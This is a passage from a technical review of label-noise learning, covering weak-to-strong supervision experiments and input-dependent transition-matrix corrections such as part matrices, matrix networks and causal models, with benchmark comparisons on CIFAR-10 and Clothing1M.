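Real errors can be more or less harmful than random ones, depending on the dataset. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) compares labels from BiomedCLIP, a model that relates medical images to text, with clean labels flipped at random at the same overall rate. On tissue images and skin lesions, students trained on BiomedCLIP's labels had an AUC 0.08 to 0.20 lower than students trained on the randomly flipped labels. For skin lesions, the gap narrowed from about 0.19 with up to 100 clean labels to 0.075 with 1,000. But on chest X-rays, students trained on BiomedCLIP's labels had an AUC 0.03 to 0.04 higher.

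Rare findings might explain the reversal. If 5% of X-rays show a finding and 28% of the labels are flipped at random, the labels contain more than seven false positives for every true positive. A model with the same overall error rate could make far fewer false positives on a rare finding, because its error rates within each class can still differ from those of random flipping.

In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied supervisors that learn a misleading cue. In one of their four datasets, most waterbirds appear against water and most land birds against land. A supervisor trained on these photographs may rely on the background and misclassify the minority of birds that appear against the opposite one. The researchers varied the share of minority photographs in the supervisor's training data and, separately, in the data it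 labelled for the student.

When the supervisor's and student's data had the same skew, students beat their supervisors on all four datasets. Making only the student's data more balanced reduced the gain. Balanced data usually helps against misleading cues, but here the added minority photographs came with labels from a supervisor that handles such photographs badly. When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, adding minority photographs increased the gain.

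The experiment changes both the number of wrong labels the student receives and their pattern. A supervisor that errs on 5% of typical photographs and 40% of minority ones mislabels about 7% of a set with 5% minority photographs, and 22.5% of a balanced set.

The student was retrained on the weak labels of the inputs where it was most confident, with a loss that penalises it less for confidently disagreeing with those labels. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. With a skewed supervisor, selecting inputs this way discarded a disproportionate share of the minority photographs. Burns and colleagues had tried the same loss on their tasks without the selection step and found no improvement.

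### Do networks learn errors that are simple to describe?

Writers on AI safety disagree about what such experiments imply for human supervision. Some worry that people's errors, such as a preference for long answers, are regular enough to describe in a few words, and that a capable model will learn them along with the intended task.

Image classifiers can stay accurate when many of the labels in a class name one particular wrong class. On the optimistic reading, this suggests that networks don't readily learn simple errors, because a network that did should do badly here. But the right label was still the most common one, and a classifier reports only the most probable class. A network can therefore learn that a fifth of all ones are labeled "seven" and still answer "one". If this explanation is right, accuracy should collapse once the wrong label becomes as common as the right one.

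*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) supports the reply. With half the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, a classifier scored 85.4% when each wrong label was a random class and 40.7% when it was always the next class on the list. In the second case, the right and wrong labels were equally common. But the reply does not explain why accuracy in some experiments falls well before the two labels become equally common, though limited data might. Both sides rely on noise that is random within each class, which is weak evidence about errors tied to particular inputs.

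The language-model results can also be read in two ways. Critics roughly estimate from the published charts that the supervisor is right on 60% of inputs, and that the student agrees with 90% of the supervisor's right labels and 70% of its wrong ones. On these estimates, the student is wrong on 34% of inputs, including 28% where it makes the same error as the supervisor. If the student copied all of these shared errors, imitation would be the main obstacle to better students.

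Optimists point out that a student can share its supervisor's errors without copying them, because some questions are hard for both models. If the student would have gotten 30% of the supervisor's missed questions wrong even after training on clean labels, copying would account for 16 points instead of 28. Optimists also cite the decline in shared errors as student models get larger.

In the controlled experiments, students copied errors that depended on prompt length or that the prompt itself revealed, but largely ignored random errors. The extent to which a much stronger student would copy a human supervisor's errors depends on how easily it can predict them, which none of these experiments measured.

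### What flipped labels show about real supervisors

Experiments with artificial label flips can show that the pattern of errors matters, because researchers choose the pattern and hold the error rate fixed, but they cannot show which pattern a real supervisor follows. Burns and colleagues note that it is easy to choose errors from which students generalise well, but that those errors may be very unlike the errors of human supervisors. The same limit applies to the artificial noise used to test the corrections in the next section, which build a matrix from parts of the input.

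Flipping labels also tends to produce extreme error rates. For example, flipping the labels of the longest prompts makes the error rate 100% in one region and zero elsewhere, while the clusters of papers in the previous section had rates in between. Some studies of fine-tuned language models have not varied the error pattern. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) notes that an earlier comparison by Li and Sen found wrong labels more harmful than grammatical or typing errors, but did not vary the structure of the wrong labels. The artificial errors in the 2026 paper confuse pairs of classes that are also hard for models trained on clean labels to separate.

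Even when the comparison uses a real weak model, its labels may differ from flipped clean labels in more than which inputs are wrong. In the main language experiments, the student received the supervisor's probabilities, so doubtful labels differed from confident ones. Flipped clean labels don't include this information unless the researchers add it.

A test of the class-level assumption needs artificial labels that match the supervisor's whole confusion matrix, not just its overall error rate. Wei and colleagues matched the whole matrix when they compared human and artificial labels. The weak-to-strong experiments described here matched only the overall rate, so unequal error rates between classes could explain part of the difference they found between real and random errors.

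## Transition matrices built from parts of the input

A matrix T(x) that changes with the input could represent a supervisor that misses sarcasm but not plain complaints. Weak labels alone do not determine such a matrix, so estimating it requires another assumption. In *Part-dependent Label Noise*, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020) assume that the noise on an input depends only on its parts. They argue that people recognise objects by their parts, so annotators probably label by parts too, and make errors when they link a part to the wrong class.

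### One matrix for each part

The method breaks every input down into the same r parts. An input x is a list of numbers, and each part wⱼ is a list of the same length. The method looks for parts and weights that rebuild the inputs as closely as possible:

x ≈ Σⱼ hⱼ(x) wⱼ.

The weights hⱼ(x) are never negative and sum to one for each input. In practice, each input is represented by features from a network trained on the weak labels, so a part need not look like an ear or a wheel.

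Each part also has its own transition matrix P⁽ʲ⁾, and the matrix for an input mixes these with the same weights:

T(x) = Σⱼ hⱼ(x) P⁽ʲ⁾.

The weights sum to one, so each row of T(x) does too. Reusing the weights is the central assumption. If the method had to learn separate weights for the matrices, many combinations of weights and part matrices would give the same T(x).

Suppose reviews have two parts, plain wording and sarcastic wording, and the supervisor has these error rates:

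| | Positive reviews labelled negative | Negative reviews labelled positive |
|---|---|---|
| Plain part | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Sarcastic part | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Review with weights 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.195 |

The last row is the weighted average of the other two. For negative reviews, this gives 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.72 = 0.195. Forward correction then works as before, except that each review has its own matrix.

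### Fitting the part matrices from anchor points

An anchor point for class i still reveals row i of the matrix, but only at that one input. Xia and colleagues treat each anchor as an equation about the parts. Let a and b be the chances that the supervisor labels a negative review positive because of its plain and its sarcastic part. An anchor with weights 0.9 and 0.1 and a 9% chance of the label "positive" gives

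0.9a + 0.1b = 0.09.

The true values a = 0.02 and b = 0.72 satisfy this, but so do a = b = 0.09, and so do a = 0.1 and b = 0. A second anchor, with weights of 0.5 each and a 37% chance of "positive", leaves only the true values. With r parts, each entry of a row has r unknowns, so each class needs at least r anchors whose weights give r independent equations. With more than r anchors, the method picks the part matrices with the smallest total squared error.

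Ten classes and ten parts require at least 100 anchors, and the part matrices have 900 free entries, compared with 90 for a single matrix.

When nobody supplies anchors, the method picks them from the noisy data. These tend to be easy inputs, which makes the estimate sensitive to small errors. Suppose both anchors are mostly plain, with sarcastic weights of 0.05 and 0.1, and their true chances of "positive" are 5.5% and 9%. If the network estimates the first chance as 6.5%, the solution for the sarcastic part drops from 72% to 54%.

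To allow for poor anchors, Xia and colleagues add a slack matrix ΔT to T(x). ΔT starts at zero, and training adjusts it together with the classifier, setting negative entries to zero and rescaling the rows. They took the idea from T-Revision, which adds slack to a single class-level matrix.

The same ΔT is used for all inputs, so it can correct an error that the estimated matrices share but can't add variation that the parts don't capture. ΔT probably also changes very little. The learning rate at this stage was 5 × 10⁻⁷, which would let an entry change by about 0.02 in a hundred passes through CIFAR-10.

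The best version of the method uses reweighting instead of forward correction. It multiplies the ordinary loss on an example with weak label j by qⱼ(x) / (T(x)ᵀq(x))ⱼ, where q(x) is the student's estimate of the clean posterior. An example counts for less if its weak label is more likely to be observed than to be true.

### The results in 2020

Xia and colleagues ran most of their tests on artificial input-dependent noise. These are the accuracies on clean CIFAR-10 test images:

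| Method | 10% wrong | 30% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 74.49% | 60.48% | 38.86% |
| Forward correction, one matrix | 73.45% | 60.21% | 40.75% |
| T-Revision, one matrix with slack | 74.61% | 64.09% | 42.57% |
| Joint, which revises labels during training | 76.89% | 69.03% | 44.72% |
| Part matrices, forward correction | 76.01% | 65.25% | 46.88% |
| Part matrices, reweighting and slack | 79.01% | 72.28% | 53.98% |

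At 50% noise, the full method beat T-Revision, the best class-level matrix method, by 11 points and Joint, the best competitor of any kind, by nine. The lead over T-Revision is statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.001), but the lead over Joint is not (p = 0.06) because Joint's accuracy varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 7.7 points).

The only text dataset, NEWS, contains news posts in 20 classes. At 50% noise, the full method scored 62.77% and T-Revision 59.29%. This gain depended on reweighting, because with forward correction the part matrices scored 53.63%, or 54.23% with slack, both slightly below training without correction (54.75%).

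On Clothing1M, whose errors are real, the full method reached 71.67% and T-Revision 70.97%. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that the noise in Clothing1M depends on the input, but the prediction test by Chen and colleagues is far stronger evidence. A lead of 0.7 points is small for a test set of 10,000 images, where each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.45 points. It is also smaller than the differences between laboratories' results for the same method. Xia and colleagues report 70.12% for DMI, while *A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) reports 72.46%, which would put DMI ahead of the part matrices. The best result in the 2020 paper's table is 74.17%.

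Other methods soon outperformed the part matrices on artificial noise too. Yang and colleagues, who use a network to estimate an input-dependent matrix, report CIFAR-10 accuracies 5.83 points higher at 10% noise and 7.01 points higher at 40%. The linear classifier on pretrained features, described in the second section, also did better, without using a transition matrix.

### Artificial noise that ignores difficulty

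The large gains come from artificial noise, so their meaning depends on how Xia and colleagues made it. For each input x with true class y, their generator does the following:

1. Draw a flip rate q from a bell curve centred on the chosen noise level, with a standard deviation of 0.1, cut off at 0 and 1.
2. Multiply x by a table of random numbers belonging to class y, which gives one score for each class.
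3. Remove the true class and convert the remaining scores into probabilities.
4. Keep the true label with probability 1 − q. Otherwise, draw a wrong label according to those probabilities.

The first step does not use x, so the input affects which wrong label it gets but not how likely it is to get one. If this generator had labelled the 10,000 negative reviews, the error rate would have been the same for sarcastic and plain complaints, apart from chance. Individual inputs have different flip rates, but the rate cannot be predicted from the input, so a student cannot learn which inputs are unreliable.

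A weak supervisor is dangerous when its errors concentrate on difficult or unusual inputs, and the generator's errors do not. A class-level matrix with the right averages has the correct diagonal for every recognisable group. Only its off-diagonal entries, which give the probability of each wrong label, are incorrect.

At 50% noise, it matters which wrong class a label flips to. A CIFAR-10 picture contains 3,072 numbers, so the random scores usually lie far apart and one wrong class gets nearly all the probability of error. Among similar pictures of one class, the right label and one particular wrong label are then about equally common, so accuracy should fall steeply near this point. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, accuracy without correction fell from 86% at 30% noise to 66% at 40% and 48% at 50%.

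A matrix that varies with the input can break such ties. Suppose half of all dogs and frogs are photographed on grass, where the generator labels half the dogs "frog" and half the frogs "deer". Elsewhere, it labels half the dogs "cat" and half the frogs "dog". If similar grass pictures are labelled half "dog" and half "frog", they must show dogs, because half of any frogs would be labelled "deer". With a class-level matrix, which averages over both settings, the same pictures would look like an even mixture of dogs and frogs.

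The part matrices captured only a little of this variation. Xia and colleagues measured the total difference between the estimated and true rows for each test image at 50% noise, on a scale from 0 to 2. The difference was 0.945 for a class-level matrix, about 0.83 for the part matrices and 0.80 for the part matrices with slack. Someone who knew every destination but not the flip rates would score about 0.16. The full method closed just under a fifth of the gap between the class-level matrix and this best possible estimate. Varying the number of parts from 10 to 20 made almost no difference.

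This measure also covers only the row of the true class, the only row the generator uses, whereas forward correction uses every row. Cheng and colleagues, who require nearby inputs to have similar matrices, scored their 2022 estimates the same way. Correction may fail even with a perfect T(x). *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) examines why ideal correction fails, in a setting where the matrix may vary with the input.

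### What other benchmarks reveal about the gains

The generator became a common benchmark. *Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) calls its noise "strongly instance-dependent", but the input strongly affects only which wrong label an example gets, not how likely its label is to be wrong. That paper and *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) use a variant with one table of random numbers for all true classes, but they draw the flip rates the same way as the original generator.

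Class-level correction can do well on this kind of noise. *A Second-Order Approach*, which also uses the recipe, reports accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong: 76.2% for training without correction, 79.4% for forward correction and 84.1% for T-Revision. Xia and colleagues reported 49.8%, 47.2% and 50.4% for the same three methods. Both studies used a 34-layer network, but Xia and colleagues trained without randomly altered copies of the images, which may explain part of the difference. The gap between the two studies is much larger than the part matrices' lead in 2020.

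*From Noisy Prediction to True Label* (Bae, Shin and colleagues, 2022) compares the generator's noise with noise that does depend on how difficult an image is. The second kind mislabels the images that a classifier is least sure about, and it also depends on which classes look alike. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong.

| Method | Flip rate unrelated to the image | Errors on uncertain images |
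|---|---|---|
| No correction | 53.9% | 61.8% |
| Forward correction, one matrix | 54.5% | 63.5% |
| Dual-T, a refined estimate of one matrix | 71.2% | 63.1% |
| CausalNL, a matrix for each input | 60.4% | 63.5% |
| Co-teaching, two networks that select examples for each other | 75.2% | 66.6% |

Dual-T gained 17 points on the first kind of noise and about one point on the second. Co-teaching's gain fell from 21 points to five. Part of the reason may be that the second kind hurt uncorrected training less, because the student would have misclassified some of the uncertain images anyway. Bae and colleagues did not test the part matrices, but the comparison is a reason to doubt that an 11-point lead would hold under a different kind of noise. Dual-T's success also shows that a good class-level matrix can correct for much of the noise the generator produces.

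Results for medical images are less favourable to class-level methods. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) finds that methods estimating a single matrix do much worse with input-dependent noise than with evenly spread noise. With evenly spread noise, the matrix estimates still deteriorated once more than half the labels were wrong.

Newer generators make label errors depend on the input or the labeller. In *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021), a noisy label depends on the input, the true label and the rater. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) blur CIFAR-10 photographs or add fog or random specks, have four trained classifiers label the damaged images, and give each image the label from one classifier chosen at random. The errors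 fall on images that the damage makes hard to classify, and many of the wrong labels are in the same few classes, often "cat" for blurred images and "frog" for images with random specks.

Islam and colleagues tested ordinary training, Co-teaching and DivideMix. At low and medium noise, all three did about as well on this benchmark as on an older one whose errors come from unreliable classifiers. At high noise, Co-teaching and DivideMix failed in ways they had not on the older benchmark at similar noise rates. So the noise rate alone does not determine how hard the noise is to handle. However, the study did not test part matrices or any other transition matrix.

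Their measure of input dependence has the same limitation as the 2020 generator. It is the average squared distance between an input's label probabilities and the average for its class, so class-conditional noise scores zero. Five kinds of damage that made 47% to 65% of the labels wrong scored between 0.14 and 0.22. At 50% noise, the 2020 generator would score about 0.24 if each input could be mislabeled as only one wrong class and those wrong classes were evenly spread. A high score can therefore come entirely from differences in which wrong class each input receives, and does not show that errors gather on difficult inputs.

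### Do the weights that rebuild an input also govern its errors?

One NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of *Part-dependent Label Noise* thought its central assumption was unrealistic, because parts fitted on easy anchor points may not describe the hard inputs of the same class, and asked for better support for the shared weights. This reviewer also worried about taking features from a network trained on wrong labels, but raised their rating from marginal to clear acceptance after the authors replied. Another reviewer still saw no theoretical justification for the method.

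Some human annotators' errors fit the assumption well. In the flatfish photographs that workers labelled "man", the man may take up more of the picture than the fish, so the part that contributes most to rebuilding the image could also contribute most to the label.

The features that matter most for reconstructing an image may matter less for classifying it. A small detail such as a beak may distinguish two species of bird but contribute almost nothing to reconstructing the photograph. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) trained classifiers on reduced versions of small photographs. Accuracy was 45% when the images kept the directions with 90% of the variation in the pixels, and 55% when the images kept only the directions with the least variation, which held 20% of the total.

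This does not refute the method, because Xia and colleagues reconstruct a trained network's features instead of pixels, and those features already emphasise what separates the labels. The squared error still gives more weight to features that vary a lot, whether or not they affect the annotator's mistakes. Bae and colleagues raise a similar objection to CausalNL, which learns to regenerate the image. In a photograph of churros with chocolate, CausalNL relied on the chocolate as well as the churros, while Bae and colleagues' method, which does not regenerate the image, relied mainly on the churros.

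The argument from human perception does not carry over to weak models. A small language model may react to a few words and ignore the rest of the text. For a negative review that is half plain complaint and half sarcasm, with weights of 0.5 each, the part matrices from the example give a 37% chance of the wrong label. If one plain complaint is enough for the small model to recognise a negative review, the true chance is close to 2%. A weighted average cannot represent a cue that overrides the others, even when the weights and the part matrices are exactly right.

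The weights also have only an indirect connection to the supervisor, because they come from a separate network trained on its labels. Reviews may differ more in product and length than in sarcasm. The parts would then reflect product and length, and the sarcastic reviews would be spread across all of them. Every part matrix would contain roughly the average error rate, so T(x) would hardly differ from a class-level matrix.

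Uzunoğlu and colleagues showed with their trust functions that a supervisor's errors can still be predictable from features. But those functions were trained on answers known to be right or wrong, so they could learn what distinguished the two, whereas reconstruction doesn't use that information.

*Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* finds that when language models mislabel an item, they tend to choose among a few plausible alternatives that depend on the item. Part matrices could represent these errors if the parts corresponded to the subjects of the texts. The clusters in *Where LLM Annotators Fail* are a simple version of this idea, in which every document consists of a single part. Accuracy differs between those clusters, which suggests that features learned without labels can track a language model's reliability, but the cluster-level estimates improved the student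 models only slightly.

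## Other corrections that let noise depend on features

Part matrices limit how freely T(x) can vary by building every matrix from the same few pieces. Other methods use a neural network that outputs T(x), a penalty that gives similar inputs similar matrices, or a causal model of how inputs and labels arise. One method changes the labels instead of using a matrix. All of these methods must treat some inferred labels as correct, and those labels come mostly from easy inputs.

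### A network that outputs the matrix

Yang and colleagues start from y*, the most probable true class of an input x. T*(x)[i, j] is the probability that an input x with y* = i receives weak label j. Of the lukewarm reviews in the first section, 30% are positive, so y* is "negative" for all of them. The supervisor labels 55% of them positive, so the entry for "negative" to "positive" is 0.55, compared with 0.4 in the ordinary matrix.

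The advantage of y* is that it depends only on the input. If the flip rates have a known upper limit ρ, the weak labels therefore reveal y* for some inputs. The method has three steps:

1. Train a network briefly on the weak labels. Select every input for which it gives one label a probability above (1 + ρ)/2, and take that label as y*.
2. On the m selected inputs, train a second network to output T*(x). Its loss is −(1/m) Σ log T*(x)[y*, ỹ], where ỹ is the input's weak label.
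3. Fix the second network and train the student f on all n inputs with forward correction. The loss is −(1/n) Σ log Σᵢ fᵢ(x) T*(x)[i, ỹ].

The selection rule comes from *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise*, where people labelled some of the inputs that the rule left out. Yang and colleagues use no hand labels, so the second network has to extrapolate to the inputs the rule leaves out.

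Suppose the small model mislabels 2% of plain reviews of either class and 72% of sarcastic complaints, and that the networks can recognise sarcasm. Yang and colleagues set ρ to 0.3 in all their experiments, which puts the cutoff at 0.65. A network that has accurately learned the weak labels gives a sarcastic complaint a probability of 0.72 for "positive". This is above the cutoff, so Step 1 selects the complaint with the wrong class.

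In step 2, the matrix network learns from such reviews that a positive review in a sarcastic tone gets the label "positive" 72% of the time. No sarcastic review enters with y* = "negative", so the network extrapolates the "negative" row from plain complaints, which get the label "positive" 2% of the time. In step 3, the student's probability q for "positive" must satisfy 0.72q + 0.02(1 − q) = 0.72, so the student gives the sarcastic complaint a probability of 1 of being positive.

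A higher limit ρ keeps the complaint out of the selected set, but then both rows come from plain reviews:

| Source of the matrix for sarcastic reviews | "Positive" label if truly positive | "Positive" label if truly negative | Student's probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned with ρ = 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Learned with ρ = 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| True error rates | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.00 |

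The last row uses the error rates for sarcastic wording from the previous section. De Juan and colleagues require a class-level matrix to make each label more likely for its own class than for any other, and the true matrix for this row meets that condition. Correction would work with the true matrix, but it is hard to estimate.

Because the cutoff is never below one half, an accurate network can never select an input with its correct class if most weak labels on that kind of input are wrong. The data used to train the matrix network therefore lack the errors that do lasting harm.

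An inaccurate network could do better. After a few passes through the data, it may have learned the usual signs of a complaint but not yet how the small model labels sarcasm. It might then select the review as "negative", and the method would succeed because its estimate of the noisy posterior was wrong.

### Similar matrices for similar inputs

Cheng and colleagues assume that closer inputs should have more similar transition matrices. They base this on evidence that people tend to give similar-looking things the same label, and so make the same mistakes on ambiguous pictures that look alike.

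They use the same selection rule, but repeat it in every pass through the data. On the selected inputs, they train the student f and the matrix network together to minimise

R + λ(M_same − M_diff).

R is the forward-correction loss with T(x) in place of a fixed matrix. M_same sums ‖T(xᵢ) − T(xⱼ)‖² over pairs of neighbours with the same weak label, and M_diff sums it over pairs with different weak labels. An input's neighbours are the seven inputs with the most similar features. The weight λ is 0.3. In the better of two versions, closer pairs count for more.

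Subtracting M_diff discourages the trivial solution in which every T(x) is the identity matrix, because M_diff would then be zero. But it also conflicts with the assumption that similar inputs have similar matrices. If 72 of 100 similar sarcastic complaints are labelled positive and 28 negative, all 100 should have similar matrices, yet the loss pushes the matrices of the 28 away from those of the 72. Cheng and colleagues argue that inputs with different weak labels depend on different parts of their matrices.

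If a model always gives the same input the same label, its matrices contain only zeros and ones and differ between the 72 and the 28, so that argument has some force. But each matrix only repeats the weak label and contains no information about the true class.

The neighbours may also not be very similar to the input, because the method looks for them only within a batch of 128 inputs. With ten classes, a batch holds about 13 inputs per class, so all seven neighbours could plausibly come from the input's own class. With a hundred classes, it holds between one and two per class, so most of the neighbours must come from other classes.

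When a weak supervisor's errors are clustered, it is reasonable to assume that noise is similar within a cluster, but risky to assume the same across its edge. If the selected inputs include plain complaints but no correctly identified sarcastic ones, a smooth T(x) extends the 2% error rate from the plain complaints to the sarcastic ones nearby.

### Causal models of how labels arise

The causal approach draws on the inputs themselves. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model*, assume that the true class y helps to cause the input x. In a photograph of a house number, for example, the digit exists first. The font, the lighting and the camera angle, which they combine into a hidden variable z, also affect the picture. An annotator then produces the weak label from the picture and the true class. The joint probability is

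P(x, ỹ, y, z) = P(y) P(z) P(x | y, z) P(ỹ | y, x),

and the last factor is the transition matrix T(x).

If classes cause inputs, the clusters that inputs form contain information about the classes. CausalNL trains one network to estimate the true class y from the input x and another to estimate z, the other factors behind the picture. A third network rebuilds the picture from y and z, and a fourth predicts the weak label from x and y. Because z has only 25 dimensions on the smaller datasets, a good reconstruction also requires information from y, which encourages y to become a cluster number. To match clusters with class names, CausalNL relies on examples that two networks select for each other because their labels are easy to fit.

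This could help with sarcasm. If plain and sarcastic complaints form one cluster and z represents the tone, the mostly correct labels on plain complaints could be used to identify the whole cluster as complaints. But if sarcastic complaints look more like praise than like other complaints, they would join the wrong cluster. Reviews might also cluster by product instead of opinion. Yao and colleagues leave the question of when their assumptions determine T(x) to future work.

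The causal assumption suits product reviews, because the writer's opinion shapes the text. It is less suited to other tasks, such as judging whether an answer is correct, because correctness is a property of the finished text.

In *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024), Li, Chang and colleagues allow hidden factors, such as an annotator's carelessness, to affect the label without changing the input. They split each input into a noise-resistant part x₁, which determines the true class, and a noise-sensitive part x₂, which influences the weak label. If the split is right, the transition matrix depends on the input only through x₂. They prove that this matrix is identifiable if one can recover x₂, but most of the difficulty is in recovering it.

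Their training also relies on pairs of networks that select confident examples for each other. A further penalty pushes x₁ towards giving no information about the weak label. The penalty goes beyond their causal model, because x₁ must help to predict weak labels if it determines the true class and most weak labels are right. They acknowledge that the method may do badly when heavy noise makes reliable examples scarce.

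In *Rethinking the Value of Labels for Instance-Dependent Label Noise Learning*, Deng, Zhang and Zhang (2023) leave the transition matrix out of their causal model. They separate an input's content from its style and report higher accuracy than earlier methods on artificial and real noise.

### Correcting labels from the clear cases outward

*Learning with Feature-Dependent Label Noise* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2021) changes the labels instead of the loss. It assumes that weak labels are reliable where the true class is clear. If p(x) is the clean posterior of the positive class, the flip rates can take any value within a margin t₀ of p(x) = ½. Outside that margin, the chance of mislabelling a probably positive input is at most c₁(1 − p(x))^(1 + c₂) for some positive constants c₁ and c₂, and the limit for probably negative inputs mirrors this one.

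Progressive Label Correction first trains a network briefly on the weak labels. Where the network's prediction differs from a label and its confidence is very high, the method replaces the label with the prediction. It alternates training and replacement until no more labels change, then lowers the confidence threshold slightly and continues. Corrections therefore spread from the clearest inputs towards the ambiguous ones.

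Zhang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the final classifier makes the best decision on nearly all inputs. Besides the limit on noise, they assume that inputs occur at every level of ambiguity and that the classifier's error at any input depends only on wrong labels at inputs that are at least as clear. This last assumption means that wrong labels on ambiguous inputs cannot affect the classifier's decisions on clearer ones.

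The noise limit excludes the supervisors that matter most here. A human reader can easily tell that a plainly sarcastic complaint is negative, so p(x) is close to zero and the limit allows almost no errors, but the small model errs 72% of the time. The paper describes the assumption as covering constant error rates, but taken literally, the limit rules out even a constant 5% error rate on inputs whose class is certain.

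When the assumption fails, the procedure can make the labels worse. If the network gives sarcastic complaints a probability of 0.72 for "positive", its prediction will differ from the 280 correct labels among the 1,000. Once the threshold falls far enough, the procedure changes those 280 labels to "positive", leaving no correct labels for sarcastic complaints.

### How easy the selected examples are

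Yang and colleagues report how many of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images passed their selection and how often the inferred class was right. The artificial noise comes from a variant of the generator that Xia and colleagues used for part matrices.

| Labels wrong | Selected with cutoff 0.65 | Inferred class right | Selected with cutoff 0.75 | Inferred class right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27,983 | 98% | 19,983 | 99% |
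| 30% | 17,673 | 96% | 10,673 | 99% |
| 50% | 8,029 | 94% | 5,098 | 98% |

The generator draws flip rates independently of the image. With 10% noise, the true class of almost any image therefore has a noisy posterior of nearly 0.9, and an accurate network would select almost all of them. The real network selected 56%, presumably the images that were easiest for it to recognise. With 50% noise, the true class has a noisy posterior of only about one half, so an accurate network would select no images. The 8,029 that passed must have done so because the network was overconfident.

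Learning the noise from easy images does little harm in this benchmark, because hard images have the same average flip rate and one fixed rule turns pixels into wrong labels for both. Yang and colleagues state that their matrix network will extend to unselected inputs if these share the patterns that cause errors in the selected ones. The benchmark's generator guarantees that this condition holds. A weak supervisor that fails on hard inputs for reasons that do not arise on easy ones does not meet it.

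The unselected inputs are still useful for training. When Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on only the selected images from Clothing1M, it scored 62.4%, compared with 68.9% for one trained on all the weak labels without correction. The full method scored 73.4%.

The matrices may not account for all of that improvement. The learning rate in step 3 is 5 × 10⁻⁷, so small that the student can hardly move from its starting point. That alone would limit how many wrong labels it memorises. Running the same schedule without a matrix would separate the two effects, but the reported ablations do not include this test.

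### Comparisons on artificial noise

Accuracies from different papers are not comparable, even for the same dataset, noise level and type of network. On CIFAR-10 with 50% input-dependent noise and a 34-layer network, training without correction reached 39.4% accuracy in Yao et al., 51.5% in Yang et al. and 58.9% in Cheng et al. These differences are larger than most of the gains reported in the papers.

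Cheng and colleagues ran several methods on one platform with the same network, which gives the best available comparison. These are their CIFAR-10 results:

| Method | 10% wrong | 30% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88.86% | 82.42% | 58.93% |
| Forward correction, one matrix | 91.71% | 86.93% | 65.91% |
| Part matrices | 90.32% | 85.33% | 64.58% |
| Matrix network (Yang and colleagues) | 90.45% | 84.55% | 63.33% |
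| Similar matrices for neighbours (Cheng and colleagues) | 92.91% | 90.73% | 73.77% |

A single matrix did better than both the part matrices and the matrix network at all three noise levels shown. In their own paper, Yang and colleagues had beaten forward correction 81.7% to 72.4% with 10% noise, but that advantage disappeared under the stronger training set-up used in this comparison. They had trained without randomly altered copies of the images, which may explain why every method scored lower in their paper.

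The result depends on the dataset. On photographs of house numbers with 50% noise, the matrix network scored 76.5% in the same set of runs, compared with 70.7% for a single matrix. On CIFAR-100 it did worse than a single matrix at four of the five noise levels.

The method of Cheng and colleagues came first in all of these comparisons, but it beat a single matrix by only 0.6 points on CIFAR-100 with 50% noise. They also chose λ using test accuracy on CIFAR-10, which favours their method on that dataset.

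A more accurate matrix tends to help when one matrix describes the noise. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* tested VolMinNet, which estimates a single matrix. When the errors were evenly spread, VolMinNet usually had higher accuracy if its estimate was closer to the true matrix.

Li and colleagues test input dependence more directly by removing x₂ from their method, which leaves a class-level relation between true and weak labels. On CIFAR-10, this lowered accuracy by 0.4 points with 20% noise and 2.8 points with 50%. On the house numbers with 50% noise, accuracy rose from 92.6% to 92.9%. The class-level version still scored 75.6% on CIFAR-10 with 50% noise, compared with 46.3% for ordinary forward correction in their table. So most of their method's advantage over forward correction does not come from letting the noise depend on the input.

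In its own paper, CausalNL scored 77.4% on CIFAR-10 with 50% noise, while the best competing method scored 50.4%. The gain was much smaller in the runs by Bae and colleagues in the previous section, at most 6.5 points over no correction with 40% noise.

Zhang and colleagues also tested noise that depends on difficulty. They changed labels from an image's most probable class to its second most probable one, and did so more often when a network trained on clean labels was less sure. On CIFAR-10, their procedure gained 4.6 to 4.9 points over no correction with 35% of the labels wrong, and 0.5 to 1.7 points with 70% wrong. The small gain at 70% is understandable, because one particular wrong label then outnumbers the right one on most images. But this does not explain why the gain at 70% was still 4.4 to 6.6 points on CIFAR-100.

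### Comparisons on real label errors

On Clothing1M, the methods in this table all use a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet, and none of them trains on the clean labels:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 68.9% |
| Forward correction, one matrix | 69.8–69.9% |
| CausalNL, as first reported | 72.2% |
| CausalNL, as reported by Li and colleagues | 68.9% |
| Causal transition matrix (Li and colleagues) | 72.3% |
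| The same without input dependence | 70.5% |
| Similar matrices for neighbours | 73.3% |
| Matrix network | 73.4% |
| DivideMix | 74.7% |
| DivideMix with similar matrices for neighbours | 74.8% |

The input-dependent matrices in this table beat a single matrix by two to four points in the studies that introduced them. The advantage was less consistent in the CIFAR-10 runs by Cheng and colleagues, where the matrix network did worse than a single matrix. CausalNL's gain also disappeared in the table by Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues report their own score as the best of the last ten passes through the data, which makes it slightly too favourable.

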